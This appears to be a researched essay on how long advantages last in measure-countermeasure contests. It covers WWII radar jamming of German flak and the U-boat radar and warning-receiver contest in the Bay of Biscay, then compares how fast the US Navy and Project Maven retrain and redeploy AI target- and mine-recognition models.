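The new method could not replace the old one entirely. As many as 12 or 14 radars might track a formation over its target, and an operator with three Carpets could jam only three at a time. The Americans therefore planned to combine the methods, with two or three aircraft in each formation searching for stray frequencies while the rest covered the crowded ones around 530 and 560 megahertz.

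### One bomb group's good month

An article in a wartime American radar magazine, which CDV&T reproduces, gives results for one bomb group. In July 1944 the group used chaff and barrage jamming on raids against defended targets. It lost 2.55 per cent of its sorties to flak, and another 5.5 per cent came back with major damage. In August it switched to spot jamming, and the figures fell to 0.4 and 0.8 per cent.

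The article does not give the number of sorties. A group that flew 500 in each month would have lost about 13 bombers in July and two in August, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. But jamming may not have been the only difference between the two months. The group could have had harder targets in July, and CDV&T's editor doubts the comparison because Germany's situation was changing rapidly that summer.

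The group's July losses also look unusually high. From September 1944 to the end of the war, the Eighth Air Force lost about 1,100 bombers to flak in 144,000 sorties, just under 0.8 per cent. A group losing bombers at three times that rate would probably have done better the next month whatever it did. The magazine may also have picked this group because it improved so much.

Bomber crews were also trying other ways to avoid flak. The Coast Artillery Journal's *Flak versus Heavy Bombers* (1946) describes routes that crossed the weakest defences, smaller formations, sharp changes of course, and bombers flying closer behind one another so that guns had less time to switch targets. According to the same article, flak hit 24.9 per cent of all attacking bombers in the first half of 1944 and 23.0 per cent from July to September. These figures suggest that flak was not getting much weaker in general,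 so weaker flak is less likely to explain the group's improvement. They don't show that spot jamming failed, because few aircraft had spot jammers by then. Spot jamming probably helped the group, but we can't tell how much without a similar group that kept to barrage jamming.

### Jammers in a warehouse

American factories were making Carpet jammers in large numbers by the summer of 1944, but few were reaching the bombers. Earl Cullum, an engineer who had come to England to help fit jammers to warships for the Normandy landings, visited a bomber base and found that hardly any new sets had arrived. Other bomb groups had the same complaint. Of about 500 Carpets fitted to bombers in Europe, only about 225 were still flying.

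After Cullum sent an urgent message to the Pentagon, investigators found the missing Carpet jammers at a depot in Cincinnati. The officer running the depot did not know what they did and was keeping them until he received instructions. Price's count of Carpet installations in the Eighth Air Force shows the effect.

| Date in 1944 | Barrage | Spot-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 125 | none |
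| July | 165 | 31 |
| 10 September | 141 | 62 |
| 10 October | 120 | 81 |
| 1 November | 1,342 | 126 |
| 31 December | 3,460 | 507 |

Bomber losses to flak did not fall at once. When gunners could not aim by radar, they fired unaimed shells into the patch of sky the bombers had to cross. On 25 October, the guns around Hamburg fired 24,416 heavy shells at 720 bombers and brought down one. A German flak general considered 800 shells per bomber shot down a good record.

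The High Command soon restricted unaimed fire to the most important targets because such fire was using up shells faster than factories could make them. According to Price, the jamming began to bring a clear benefit with this order. The gunners continued to fire to keep up morale in the cities, and because they hoped American crews would conclude that jamming was useless and give it up. This hope was partly met after one raid on Berlin. The Germans thought their fire had been very ineffective, but captured airmen told a German colonel that it had been accurate and that their own countermeasures had failed.

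### Fixes that got in each other's way

Wismar helped against Carpet and Würzlaus helped against chaff, but crews had trouble using them together. Würzlaus depended on a delicately tuned oscillator, and every change of frequency upset it. A crew that changed frequency to escape jamming therefore lost much of its ability to see through chaff until someone retuned the device. General Giese, a flak officer, told his interrogators that without chaff, jamming would not have succeeded, because some radars would soon have found a clear frequency.

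The Germans developed an improved device, Tastlaus, that did not need retuning. It reached units in quantity in November 1944, as thousands of Carpets were reaching the Allies. Around the end of the year the Germans also opened a C band, from 440 to 470 megahertz. They introduced one attachment that could tune across all three bands and the gaps between them, but it worked only with the old Würzlaus. Another worked with Tastlaus but could not use the gaps.

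With the C band, Würzburg's frequencies spanned 126 megahertz, from 440 to 566. According to the magazine article, apparently written a little earlier, the spread had already grown from 10 megahertz to more than 100, and the radar had received at least six modifications to help operators read through jamming. Crews had orders to use the C band only when they had to, for as short a time as possible, and never to track single aircraft that might be listening for their signals. About 4 per cent of the gun-control radars were using the band in January 1945 and about a quarter in March. Captured Germans said they met little electronic jamming on it, though chaff still troubled them.

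The anti-jamming attachments also reduced the radar's range. American designers expected similar drawbacks in their own equipment. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Catalog of Antijamming Methods and Devices* (1946), the published version of the wartime committee's catalogue, recommends radars that can change frequency easily, but warns that they take longer to develop, weigh more and may perform worse when nobody is jamming them. Spreading radars across many frequencies also required more maintenance and more kinds of spare parts.

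### What the captured crews remembered

In June 1945 two American engineers, Robert Soderman and Richard O'Brien, completed a report based on interviews with German radar crews, officers and scientists. Price reprints large parts of it. Fifteen Würzburg operators estimated how often they had tracked bombers through chaff and electronic jamming together. Five said never, one said 80 per cent of the time, and the average was 30 per cent. Their estimates covered the last months of the war, after large numbers of Carpet jammers had come into use.

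Practice had helped operators a little, even without new equipment. After the shock of the first chaff raids wore off, they stopped giving up when their screens were cluttered and tried to plot through the clutter, although they usually failed. Würzlaus made this possible, but only for operators skilled enough to keep it in tune. By the summer of 1944 the Germans seemed to be coping fairly well. Soderman and O'Brien partly credited the operators' experience, but electronic jamming was also decreasing at the time.

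The engineers' contribution is easier to separate from the operators' when it comes to frequency changes. Wismar gave crews other frequencies to use, and with practice they could switch in under a minute. But even practised crews needed the mechanic to change bands until engineers supplied better tuning units. After October 1944 skill mattered less because few clear frequencies were left. General Veith, who commanded the flak schools, said radar "at times became completely useless".

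Soderman and O'Brien concluded that jamming and chaff had cut radar-aimed flak to about a quarter of its normal effectiveness. The Joint Board used that fraction to estimate how many bombers the countermeasures had saved. Bombers from England had flown 30,000 sorties through cloud against heavily defended targets since September 1944 and had lost 150 aircraft to flak. At full effectiveness, flak would have shot down 600, so the countermeasures had saved 450 bombers. This result depends heavily on the prisoners' recollections. If flak had kept half its effectiveness, the number saved would be only 150.

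### Which stage set the pace?

Getting equipment to the crews usually took longer than inventing it. The Eighth Air Force needed thousands of Carpets, and it took more than a year to go from the first 42 bombers to large-scale use. A smaller order went faster in October 1944, when Japanese aircraft attacked American warships at night using radars on frequencies too low for the ships' most powerful jammer. Engineers at General Electric redesigned the jammer's main tube and built 50 sets by hand within a week, enough to make a start in the Pacific. The first was aboard a ship within two weeks of the request.

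Recovery could be much faster when a replacement was already in production. Early in 1944, German bombers and ground stations jammed the older American gun-control radars at Anzio, in Italy. Technicians made small improvements to the receivers, and soon afterwards 20 microwave radars arrived. These worked at much shorter wavelengths, and neither German jamming nor chaff affected them.

German engineers knew that microwave radar was the best answer to the jamming of their gun-control radars, but they had done no serious work on it before they recovered a British set from a crashed bomber early in 1943. Their microwave gun-control system, Egerland, began operational trials near Berlin around the start of 1945. The Luftwaffe ordered a thousand of these systems but received only one or two.

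Invention therefore contributed to this delay, as did Allied bombing and the effort to rescue Würzburg. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy estimates that about half of Germany's high-frequency radio engineers, some 4,000 people, were working on anti-jamming devices. Price calls the Board's account mainly self-congratulatory, so the number may be too high, but he agrees that the Germans took technicians off new radars to keep the old ones working.

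Operators were scarce on both sides. Spot jamming needed an extra man in each aircraft that used it, and the American school in Florida could not train enough of them. Lieutenant Joe Wack, the countermeasures officer of one bomb group, found volunteers among radio operators, mechanics and gunners who no longer had guns, and trained them himself. From about the end of 1943, the German army took many experienced radar operators from flak units for the infantry, and their replacements got only a brief course. German technicians thought a good operator could do a lot against jamming, but by then the flak units had few left.

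Even crews who had the equipment did not always use it. In Italy, airmen who had seen flak weaken when chaff first arrived went home after their tours, and their replacements heard rumours that jammers did more harm than good. An American engineer there doubted that crews were using more than a fifth of their countermeasures equipment. He and his colleagues arranged a three-month lecture tour that reached more than 20,000 servicemen. Afterwards, crews began sending back damp chaff that they would once have accepted.

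## How long did an advantage last in the U-boat radar contest?

*U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) reports that the advantage from a new radar or warning receiver lasted only one to two months on average, though some lasted much longer. One British radar worked for about eight months before German submarines had a receiver that could detect it, largely because the Germans were wrong about how their submarines were being found.

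McCue studied the period from January 1942 to January 1944. For each month he had the hours Allied aircraft flew and the number of U-boats they sighted. The war diary of Admiral Karl Dönitz, the U-boat commander, showed how many were in the bay. The evidence on chaff and Carpet comes mostly from particular dates and raids, so this continuous two-year record is unusual.

The U-boat radar contest involved more evasion than deception. U-boats crossed the Bay of Biscay between their bases in occupied France and the Atlantic. They ran on batteries underwater and had to surface to recharge them, and aircraft tried to catch them on the surface. A warning receiver picked up an aircraft's radar and gave the crew time to dive, but it put nothing false on the radar screen. The Germans also tried decoys, including foil-carrying balloons and buoys, with little success. Most were too small for radar to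 pick up, and an aircraft lost little by investigating one. Still, recovering from a good receiver takes the same five stages as recovering from a trick, so the timings are worth comparing.

### From Metox to Naxos

By December 1941, U-boats were surfacing only at night. Radar could find them in the dark but lost them in about the last mile, because it could not switch from transmitting to receiving fast enough to catch such a quick echo. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, developed a searchlight for the final approach. Wellington bombers carrying the Leigh Light and ASV (anti-surface vessel) Mark II radar began night patrols in about June 1942.

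The Germans had recovered a Mark II radar from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring. They found that an existing French receiver, Metox, could pick up its wavelength of about 1.5 metres, and U-boats were using Metox by September. A warning receiver has the same advantage over radar as a jammer, because the signal has to travel only one way. McCue estimates that Metox could detect a Mark II from about 15 miles away, while in practice the radar detected a surfaced submarine at about 5 miles.

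Early in 1943 the British introduced ASV Mark III, a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The German Metox receiver gave no warning of it. Metox could not receive wavelengths shorter than 130 centimetres, according to *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, a chapter by the U.S. Navy analysts Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*. Naxos, a German receiver that could detect the new radar, came into use in October.

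### Receivers for the wrong wavelength

The Germans could have had Naxos months earlier. In March 1943 the Luftwaffe captured a 10-centimetre bombing radar at Rotterdam, and German scientists soon worked out its characteristics. The U-boat command did not connect the radar with its own losses until September. Sternhell and Thorndike call this delay unexplained. McCue reports that Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, suspected a "criminal lack of liaison" between the air and naval technical staffs.

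The U-boat command knew from the sinkings that something was wrong. It first suspected an infrared detector, partly because the Germans had tried to build one. They developed paints to reduce infrared reflections, but the paints made the submarines easier to see on radar. When the British learned of the infrared theory, they planted false evidence to support it.

The Germans also blamed Metox. It gave off radio waves of its own, and experiments showed that a suitable receiver could detect them 30 miles away. A British prisoner then lied to his interrogators, telling them that Allied aircraft were homing on Metox from very long range. In early August Dönitz ordered all U-boats to stop using Metox. German engineers produced a receiver called Wanz that radiated much less, then another called Borkum that did not radiate at all. Neither could detect the 10-centimetre radar, so the sinkings continued.

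The theory about Metox was hard to dismiss because the fault was real, though it did not cause the sinkings. The Germans could not easily discover their mistake from experience at sea, since a receiver for the wrong wavelength stays silent whether or not a radar is nearby. In May 1943 they tried an early version of Naxos that did cover the right wavelength, but it was too insensitive to detect the Mark III in practice, and its silence helped persuade them that no such radar was in use.

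Because of the misdiagnosis, the Germans lost time, put engineering effort into two receivers that could not help, applied paint that did harm, and gave up whatever warning Metox still provided of older radars. The Allies made a similar mistake with the German SN-2 night-fighter radar.

### Measuring the search

A count of sightings is a poor measure of how well aircraft are searching. It goes up when they fly more hours, and it goes up when more U-boats cross the bay. Wartime analysts therefore used the sweep rate:

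sweep rate = sightings / (U-boats per square mile × flying hours)

If aircraft make 10 sightings in 1,000 hours over water with 0.0002 U-boats per square mile, their sweep rate is 10 / (0.0002 × 1,000), or 50 square miles an hour. They find as many U-boats as they would by spotting every one in 50 square miles each hour and none elsewhere.

The table applies this formula to McCue's monthly figures. He takes the searchable part of the bay as 130,000 square miles.

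| Period | Main change | Sightings | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 1942 | Night patrols with Mark II and Leigh Light | 122 | 228 |
| October 1942 to January 1943 | Metox in wide use | 61 | 60 |
| February and March 1943 | Mark III arriving | 74 | 99 |
| April to July 1943 | Mark III fully introduced | 291 | 160 |
| August and September 1943 | U-boats stay submerged as much as possible | 28 | 33 |
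| October 1943 to January 1944 | Naxos in use, U-boats still mostly submerged | 56 | 32 |

The sweep rate fell by about three quarters as Metox spread, but Sternhell and Thorndike doubted that the receiver was directly responsible. U-boats also had Metox near Trinidad, where aircraft with radar still achieved a sweep rate of 241 between August 1942 and January 1943, against 127 for aircraft without radar. They suggested that the Leigh Light had frightened U-boat crews into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and that Metox gave them the confidence to surface at night again. McCue thinks Metox worked better than they believed. Using the receiver's estimated range, his model of the search predicts sweep rates of 64 to 73 for October to January, close to the roughly 60 that aircraft achieved.

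Evidence from ships is too limited to settle the question. Fisher reports in *The Impact of German Technology on the Royal Canadian Navy* that Canadian escorts sank five U-boats in two months of summer 1942, then none for almost four months. The timing fits the arrival of Metox, but the gap could also have been bad luck.

Wartime analysts also had to estimate how many U-boats were in the bay. In July 1943 they thought there were about five at any time, but Dönitz's diary shows an average of just over ten. U-boats were staying in the bay longer because they spent more time underwater, where they moved slowly. The sweep rate for that month is 242 using the Allied estimate but 118 using the diary, so the search looked about twice as effective as it was, just as the Germans were finding a way to defeat it.

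### How fast did a gain fade?

The seasons could explain part of the pattern in the table. Aircrews see more during long summer days, and the British happened to introduce their radars in spring and early summer, while the German receivers arrived in autumn. McCue therefore removed the regular twelve-month rise and fall before measuring the effect of each innovation. He concedes that this probably also removed some of the innovations' real effect.

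His next problem was that the effects of different innovations overlapped. He assumed that they add up:

change in sweep rate this month = h₀ × innovations introduced this month + h₁ × innovations introduced last month + h₂ × innovations introduced the month before that, and so on

Here h₀ is the average effect of an innovation in its first month, h₁ its effect a month later, and so on. Suppose a new radar adds 60 square miles an hour to the sweep rate in its first month and 20 in its second. If two such radars arrive a month apart, the gain in the second month is 80. McCue worked backward from the monthly sweep rates to the values of h, separately for British and German innovations. When a device took three months to introduce, he counted a third of an innovation in each month.

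For both sides, the average effect of an innovation fell to zero between one and two months after its introduction. It then reversed, leaving the innovating side briefly worse off, and kept oscillating by smaller amounts. McCue does not attribute all of this to enemy countermeasures. For example, crews might have become overconfident in a new device, or worked harder while it was new.

The figure of one to two months is rough. The British average comes from only two radars, and every innovation counts equally, however good it was. McCue also uses only about two years of monthly readings to estimate effects up to two years after an innovation, so chance could have affected the estimates considerably. His main check is that new devices initially moved the sweep rate in the expected direction.

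The simpler history suggests longer advantages. Sweep rates stayed near 60 for four months while Metox was in wide use. After the Mark III arrived, the rates rose from February to May and were still about twice the winter level in July. Some of that rise was seasonal, and more aircraft carried the new radar each month, which would hide any decline in the effectiveness of sets installed earlier. So the one-to-two-month figure is probably better evidence of how soon an advantage starts to weaken than of how long the enemy takes to recover.

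McCue also tried to measure the time between innovations. He compared each month's adjusted sweep rate with the rates one month later, two months later, and so on. Rates tended to be similar in months up to four months apart, but not in months further apart. He concluded that something changed the contest about every five months. The correlations fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they could have been due to chance.

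The two sides introduced Mark II with the Leigh Light, Metox, Mark III and Naxos in turn over about 16 months, an average of a little over five months apart. A full cycle took longer because each side had to wait for the other. U-boats went about 13 months between getting Metox and getting a successor that worked.

### Staying underwater

Dönitz's most durable answer to radar was maximum submergence, a policy of surfacing only as much as necessary, which required no new equipment. McCue calculated the policy's effect separately and found that it faded much less than that of the average German innovation.

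This makes sense, because radar could not find a submerged submarine. A crew could also adopt the tactic as soon as the order arrived, without waiting for factories to build equipment or dockyards to fit it. Dönitz sent several changes of policy by radio to U-boats already at sea, so distributing them took almost no time.

In April 1943 Dönitz told U-boats to cross the Bay of Biscay on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their anti-aircraft guns, but the guns were not effective enough against heavy patrol aircraft. In June he had U-boats cross in groups, reasoning that one aircraft carried only enough weapons to sink one of them. The British responded by flying in loose formation, so that any aircraft that found a group could call the others. These orders must account for some of the sightings that spring and summer, so the sighting figures overstate how well the Mark III radar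 worked.

The success of maximum submergence also depended on crews following the order. Dönitz gave it in June 1942 and again in July 1943, and McCue suggests that commanders had gradually stopped following it in between. McCue's figures imply that many never adopted it after the first order. The average crossing took about 60 hours in June 1942 and 64 in July. A year later it rose from 73 hours in June to 99 in July, and the sweep rate dropped to 24 in August. The evidence that the tactic lasted therefore comes mostly from the second order. By then Dönitz was also sending U-boats along the Spanish coast and had cut back operations, so submergence alone can't explain the results.

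Maximum submergence protected U-boats very well, but it was rather bad for the German campaign because it slowed their crossings. A U-boat that spent 21 hours on the surface could cross in 42 hours, but one that surfaced for only 13 hours needed 125. A round trip therefore took about a week longer, which the crew could have spent attacking ships. In McCue's model, U-boats sink 1,568 merchant ships if they use maximum submergence throughout the two years, against 1,707 under the policies they actually followed.

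Metox was useful to U-boats for about seven months, from about September 1942 until the Mark III was fully in service in April 1943. If the next defence was Naxos in October, the gap between defences was six months and U-boats were protected for a little over half the time, much like the RAF with chaff. If it was maximum submergence in July, the gap was three months and they were protected for 70 per cent of the time.

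### What did the late arrival of Naxos cost?

McCue thinks Naxos could have entered service in April 1943 instead of October if the Luftwaffe and the navy had communicated perfectly. In his model, the earlier date would have let U-boats sink only seven more merchant ships.

This is surprisingly few, given that aircraft sank 25 submarines in the bay from April to July, out of 44 in the whole period. But U-boats returning to France already faced a long queue for repairs, and one that was saved often just lengthened it. The patrols also did more good by slowing U-boats down than by sinking them. In the model, U-boats sink 26 more ships without any patrols if they still cross submerged, and 145 more if they cross on the surface. Naxos would not have let them stay on the surface safely for the whole crossing.

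Sternhell and Thorndike took the delay more seriously and called it "a significant time factor in the U-boat war". The two views may be closer than they look, because McCue's model counts merchant ships but not the crews who drowned. It also changes only what happens in the bay, although Allied aircraft used 10-centimetre radar elsewhere in the Atlantic too. Seven ships is therefore probably too low an estimate of the delay's full effect, but it is still a reason not to judge a countermeasure only by how many targets it saves.

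The first Naxos sets to arrive were crude portable units on a stick, which a crewman carried up through the conning tower after surfacing. From October 1943 to January 1944, night-flying aircraft in the bay sighted 46 U-boats. They would have sighted 149 if radar had worked as well as before. Another 65 probable U-boats appeared on radar but vanished before aircrews could see them, which leaves 38 that escaped detection. Naxos therefore cut these sightings by at most 69 per cent, and that assumes it caused the entire shortfall. Sternhell and Thorndike put the reduction over all areas and times of day at perhaps 25 to 50 per cent.

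Allied aircrews thought Naxos was much better than it was. News of it damaged their morale, and several squadrons turned off their radar completely, although it still worked. Radar usually had a sweep rate several times that of the human eye, so switching it off could let more U-boats escape detection than Naxos did. Some airmen had suspected a German 10-centimetre receiver as early as November 1942, because contacts kept disappearing. This was long before the Germans, who had failed to believe the Allied radar existed, thought of building one.

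### Can a defeatable device have a useful career?

McCue argues that a device with an obvious counter can still be worth introducing, because the enemy has to realise it is there, argue about what it is, and then build the counter. He says a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one, in reply to critics of new weapons who often object that the other side will eventually find an answer.

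ASV Mark III is his best example. German engineers already had the technology for the Naxos receiver in early 1943, and from March they had a 10-centimetre radar to study. But they took about seven months from the Mark III's introduction to recognise the threat. They had a marginally effective receiver about a month later, and the first really good ones arrived only in April 1944. Noticing and diagnosing the threat therefore took most of the eight months before U-boats had any useful warning, and about half of the fourteen months before they had good warning.

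The Mark II's advantage was shorter. The Germans quickly worked out what it was, and a suitable receiver already existed, so Metox was in use about three months after the night patrols began. The advantage was still useful, because the patrols had made most of their 122 summer sightings by then. The British reply to Metox depended less on understanding why sightings had fallen, because a successor to the Mark II was already coming. They had invented the technology behind this 10-centimetre radar almost three years before it reached the bay.

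An even shorter wavelength gave the Allies almost no advantage. In January 1944 a bomber carrying a 3-centimetre radar crashed in Berlin. This time the Germans assumed that the Allies would soon use the wavelength against U-boats, and immediately began developing a receiver called Tunis. They began installing it in late spring, before the new radar had achieved much at sea. In Allied tests, captured sets detected aircraft at 15 miles or more. By then, U-boats were getting the snorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesel engines just below the surface, and made little use of Tunis.

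## How long does it take to retrain and redeploy a military classifier?

The US Navy can retrain the mine-recognition models on its underwater drones and install the new versions in six days to four weeks, according to differing figures from officials and a contractor. It used to take at least six months. Computing probably takes only minutes or hours of the new total. The rest is spent collecting and labelling pictures, testing the model and getting it onto the drones. If the model needs fresh approval, that can add months.

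### From a new mine to a new model

Suppose an enemy starts laying mines in casings shaped like boulders. The drones that search for mines use side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound out to both sides and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. Their model was trained on pictures of ordinary mines, so it classifies the new ones as rocks.

The navy first needs pictures of the new mine from different distances and angles, and on different kinds of seabed. Major Nick Ksiazek led the drone project at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. He told Bloomberg in 2024 that recognising objects on sand is different from recognising them on rock or among debris. So fifty pictures of one mine on one sandy seabed would be much less useful than fifty from different places.

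People then have to mark the mines in each picture, along with some real boulders, so that the model learns the difference. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. At 30 seconds an image, that is about 83 hours of work. Adding one target to an existing model should take fewer images, but someone still has to know what each picture shows. Federal News Network (2024) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, planned a labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million.

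Retraining can be very quick. In July 2026, during the RIMPAC naval exercise near Hawaii, the US Navy tested SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin system that classifies underwater sounds. *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (Naval Today, 2026) describes how two helicopters dropped floating microphones called sonobuoys. When a new target turned up, operators labelled its sound, retrained the model and sent a small update to the aircrew. Lockheed says each retraining takes under five minutes. The new model went straight to the helicopters over an encrypted radio link, according to a company statement quoted in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026).

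Those five minutes don't include capturing the sound or identifying it as a submarine. That identification is easier in an exercise, where everyone knows a submarine is taking part. The small update also suggests that the model is small, or that retraining changes only part of it. Retraining a large image model would probably take longer, though a modest update could usually be done in hours.

Next, engineers test the new model on pictures that it did not see in training, including old mines and harmless objects. A model can get better at finding boulder-shaped mines just by flagging more boulders. If an area has 1,000 boulders and the share that the model wrongly flags rises from 1 to 5 per cent, sailors have 50 false alarms to check instead of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many more of the new mines the model finds and how much time the sailors have.

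Security staff must then confirm that the software is safe to install and that nobody has tampered with it. Engineers may also have to shrink the model to run on a drone's small computer. Latent AI (2024), one of the Navy's contractors, sells software that reduces the computing power, energy and memory a model needs. One common method is to store each weight less precisely. A model with 50 million weights takes up 200 megabytes at four bytes per weight and 50 megabytes at one byte. Rounding the weights can change the model's output, so engineers need to test the compressed version as well as the original.

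Finally, someone has to load the retrained classifier onto the drones. The Navy had been losing a lot of time on this step, though it sounds like the easiest.

### Project AMMO

The Navy and DIU started Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) in 2022 to keep the mine-recognition models up to date. ExecutiveBiz reports that five companies supplied tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models. Other developers, including Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the models. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected new sensor data, trained models on a wider range of threats and sent the models back to the operators.

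DIU announced in June 2024 that the time needed to update a model had fallen from six months to a few days, according to Verdict. ExecutiveBiz reports a 97 per cent reduction during the exercise, which would cut six months to about five and a half days, so the two figures agree. Ksiazek told Bloomberg that the time needed to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week.

Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, reports in *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* that retraining time fell from twelve months to six days, and the time to deploy to the drones from six months to six days. The deployment figure matches DIU's. The retraining figure, which would be a cut of more than 98 per cent, comes only from Domino.

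It isn't clear whether the retraining and deployment periods overlap. If deployment starts only when retraining ends, the whole update once took eighteen months and now takes twelve days. But Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) refers to a "6 day cycle", which suggests that six days covers both. Another version of Domino Data Lab's case study gives two weeks for each, or four weeks in total if they don't overlap.

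| Who gives the figure | What the time covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, reported by Verdict | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
| Ksiazek of DIU, in Bloomberg | Deploying a model to the drones | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining for a wider range of threats | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Deploying a model to the drones | 6 months | 6 days |
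| Domino Data Lab, other version | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, other version | Deploying a model to the drones | 6 months | 2 weeks |

Most of the time saved in deployment probably came from no longer waiting for hardware maintenance. According to Domino, the Navy used to update the recognition software only during that maintenance, and the project separated the two schedules. Bloomberg reports that the Navy can now send a new model to a drone when it surfaces, without taking it out of the sea. A faster computer would have made almost no difference under the old system, because a finished model could sit idle, much as the Carpet jammers did in Cincinnati in 1944.

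This is a real improvement, but the Navy can make it only once. Cutting six days to six hours would mean shortening labelling, testing and approval, which is harder than shortening a maintenance schedule. These figures also measure only speed. If a retrained model is redeployed in six days but still misses half the new mines, the observer has not fully recovered.

### A week to get ready for Hormuz?

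The Navy was satisfied enough to buy much more. DIU's original contracts with all five companies were worth up to $7.5 million combined. In 2025 Domino won a $16.5 million award that also began to extend the work beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In late April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million.

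Thomas Robinson, chief operating officer of the AI firm Domino, said that drones trained to find Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week with Domino's software, instead of a year. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports his claim and says that the Navy did not immediately comment. The United States had by then fought a war with Iran, and President Trump said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the strait, which Stone reports could take months.

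Robinson was describing a hypothetical case, and his company sells the software. His figure of a week is plausible if the Navy already has plenty of sonar images of Iranian mines, because it would then have done the collecting, and perhaps the labelling, in advance. If it has to get its first images in the strait, sailors, divers or some other equipment will have to find mines there that the drones don't yet recognise, which could easily take longer than the retraining.

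### Six retrainings in five days

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, its deputy chief, said in 2018 that staff at Africa Command, where Maven first deployed an algorithm, had retrained it six times in five days, or once every 20 hours on average.

According to Floyd's account in C4ISRNET, if the software mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the video frames just before and after the mistake. Staff relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field in about a day or less. Some of the best labellers were airmen who had no other work while they waited for their security clearances.

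Maven had two advantages over a drone looking for disguised mines. Its models ran at the bases where analysts watched the video, so nobody had to install them on an aircraft. Analysts could also see the mistakes Floyd described, because the software had put a wrong label on a palm tree. If it had missed a hidden truck instead, the analyst would have had to spot the truck without its help before pressing the button.

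The early models performed poorly despite frequent retraining. In Somalia they labelled clouds as flying school buses. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off also caused problems. None of these was a deliberate disguise, so an observer may need several rounds of retraining to cope with a new country even before the enemy attempts any deception.

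Manson's figures also suggest that producing even a few usable models can take a lot of work. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre examined long after it was deployed there.

### Maven's ninety-day cycles

The Maven Smart System, Maven's best-known product today, puts intelligence from many sources on one map and helps commanders choose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped build it in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production. The Army timed the cycles to fit its exercises so that soldiers could try each version.

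Ninety days is much longer than Floyd's 20 hours, but the army was changing a whole system, including how soldiers used it. It could make small fixes more quickly. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because the developers were nearby and the algorithm still worked, though less well.

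According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. Analysts still review the software's object labels. In principle, each correction could become a new training example, so analysts would collect and label data as part of their normal work. But the pace of targeting leaves them less time to look for things the software has missed.

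The wait for a retrained classifier also depends on which other targets need new models. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, said in 2025 that the next stage of Maven meant training new models for whatever equipment or behaviour the agency wanted to prioritise, according to ExecutiveGov. A disguise that protects a few trucks may last a long time simply because another target is more urgent.

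### Approving a model or approving the method

Formal approval can take far longer than retraining. In May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to submit their image-recognition models to a 90-day check for national security use, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). If every new version had to go through this process separately, six retrainings would take 540 days instead of five days.

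Rapid retraining would be pointless if every new version of a model needed full accreditation again, and NGA may not intend that. When it launched its pilot scheme for accrediting models, NGA (2024) said that accreditation covers how a programme develops and tests its models, and how robust those methods are. An agency that trusts the methods can approve later versions with a shorter check. Project AMMO seems to have benefited from a similar arrangement. Domino provided a shared computing environment that met the Pentagon's security requirements, so three teams of contractors could work in it without each building their own.

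A retrained model may pass the usual tests and still fail in a way they don't cover. Commanders might reasonably accept this risk for a model that helps sailors review sonar images. They should want a longer check if the model guides a weapon, because a mistake would be much harder to catch.

### How much work is it?

In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, a study prepared for the Naval Postgraduate School, US Army officers Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024) estimate the labour needed to keep a model up to date for a year. They imagine a brigade with a target-recognition system on its tanks or drones. Each year the brigade takes part in one or two large exercises and makes one trip to a major training centre, where the scenery is different from home.

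The study estimates that an ordinary retraining takes 32 hours of work, including the time to put the model back into operation. Collecting and labelling the data takes another 120 hours. The study assumes that three people work on the data and two on the retraining, so the data takes five working days and the retraining then takes two. The total of seven days is close to Project AMMO's six, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

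At the training centre, collecting and labelling data rises to 320 hours, while retraining rises only to 40. The same five people would then need about 16 working days. Staff would also spend 320 hours monitoring the data and the model. Retraining, which includes both the computing and reinstalling the model, is therefore about 6 per cent of the 680-hour total.

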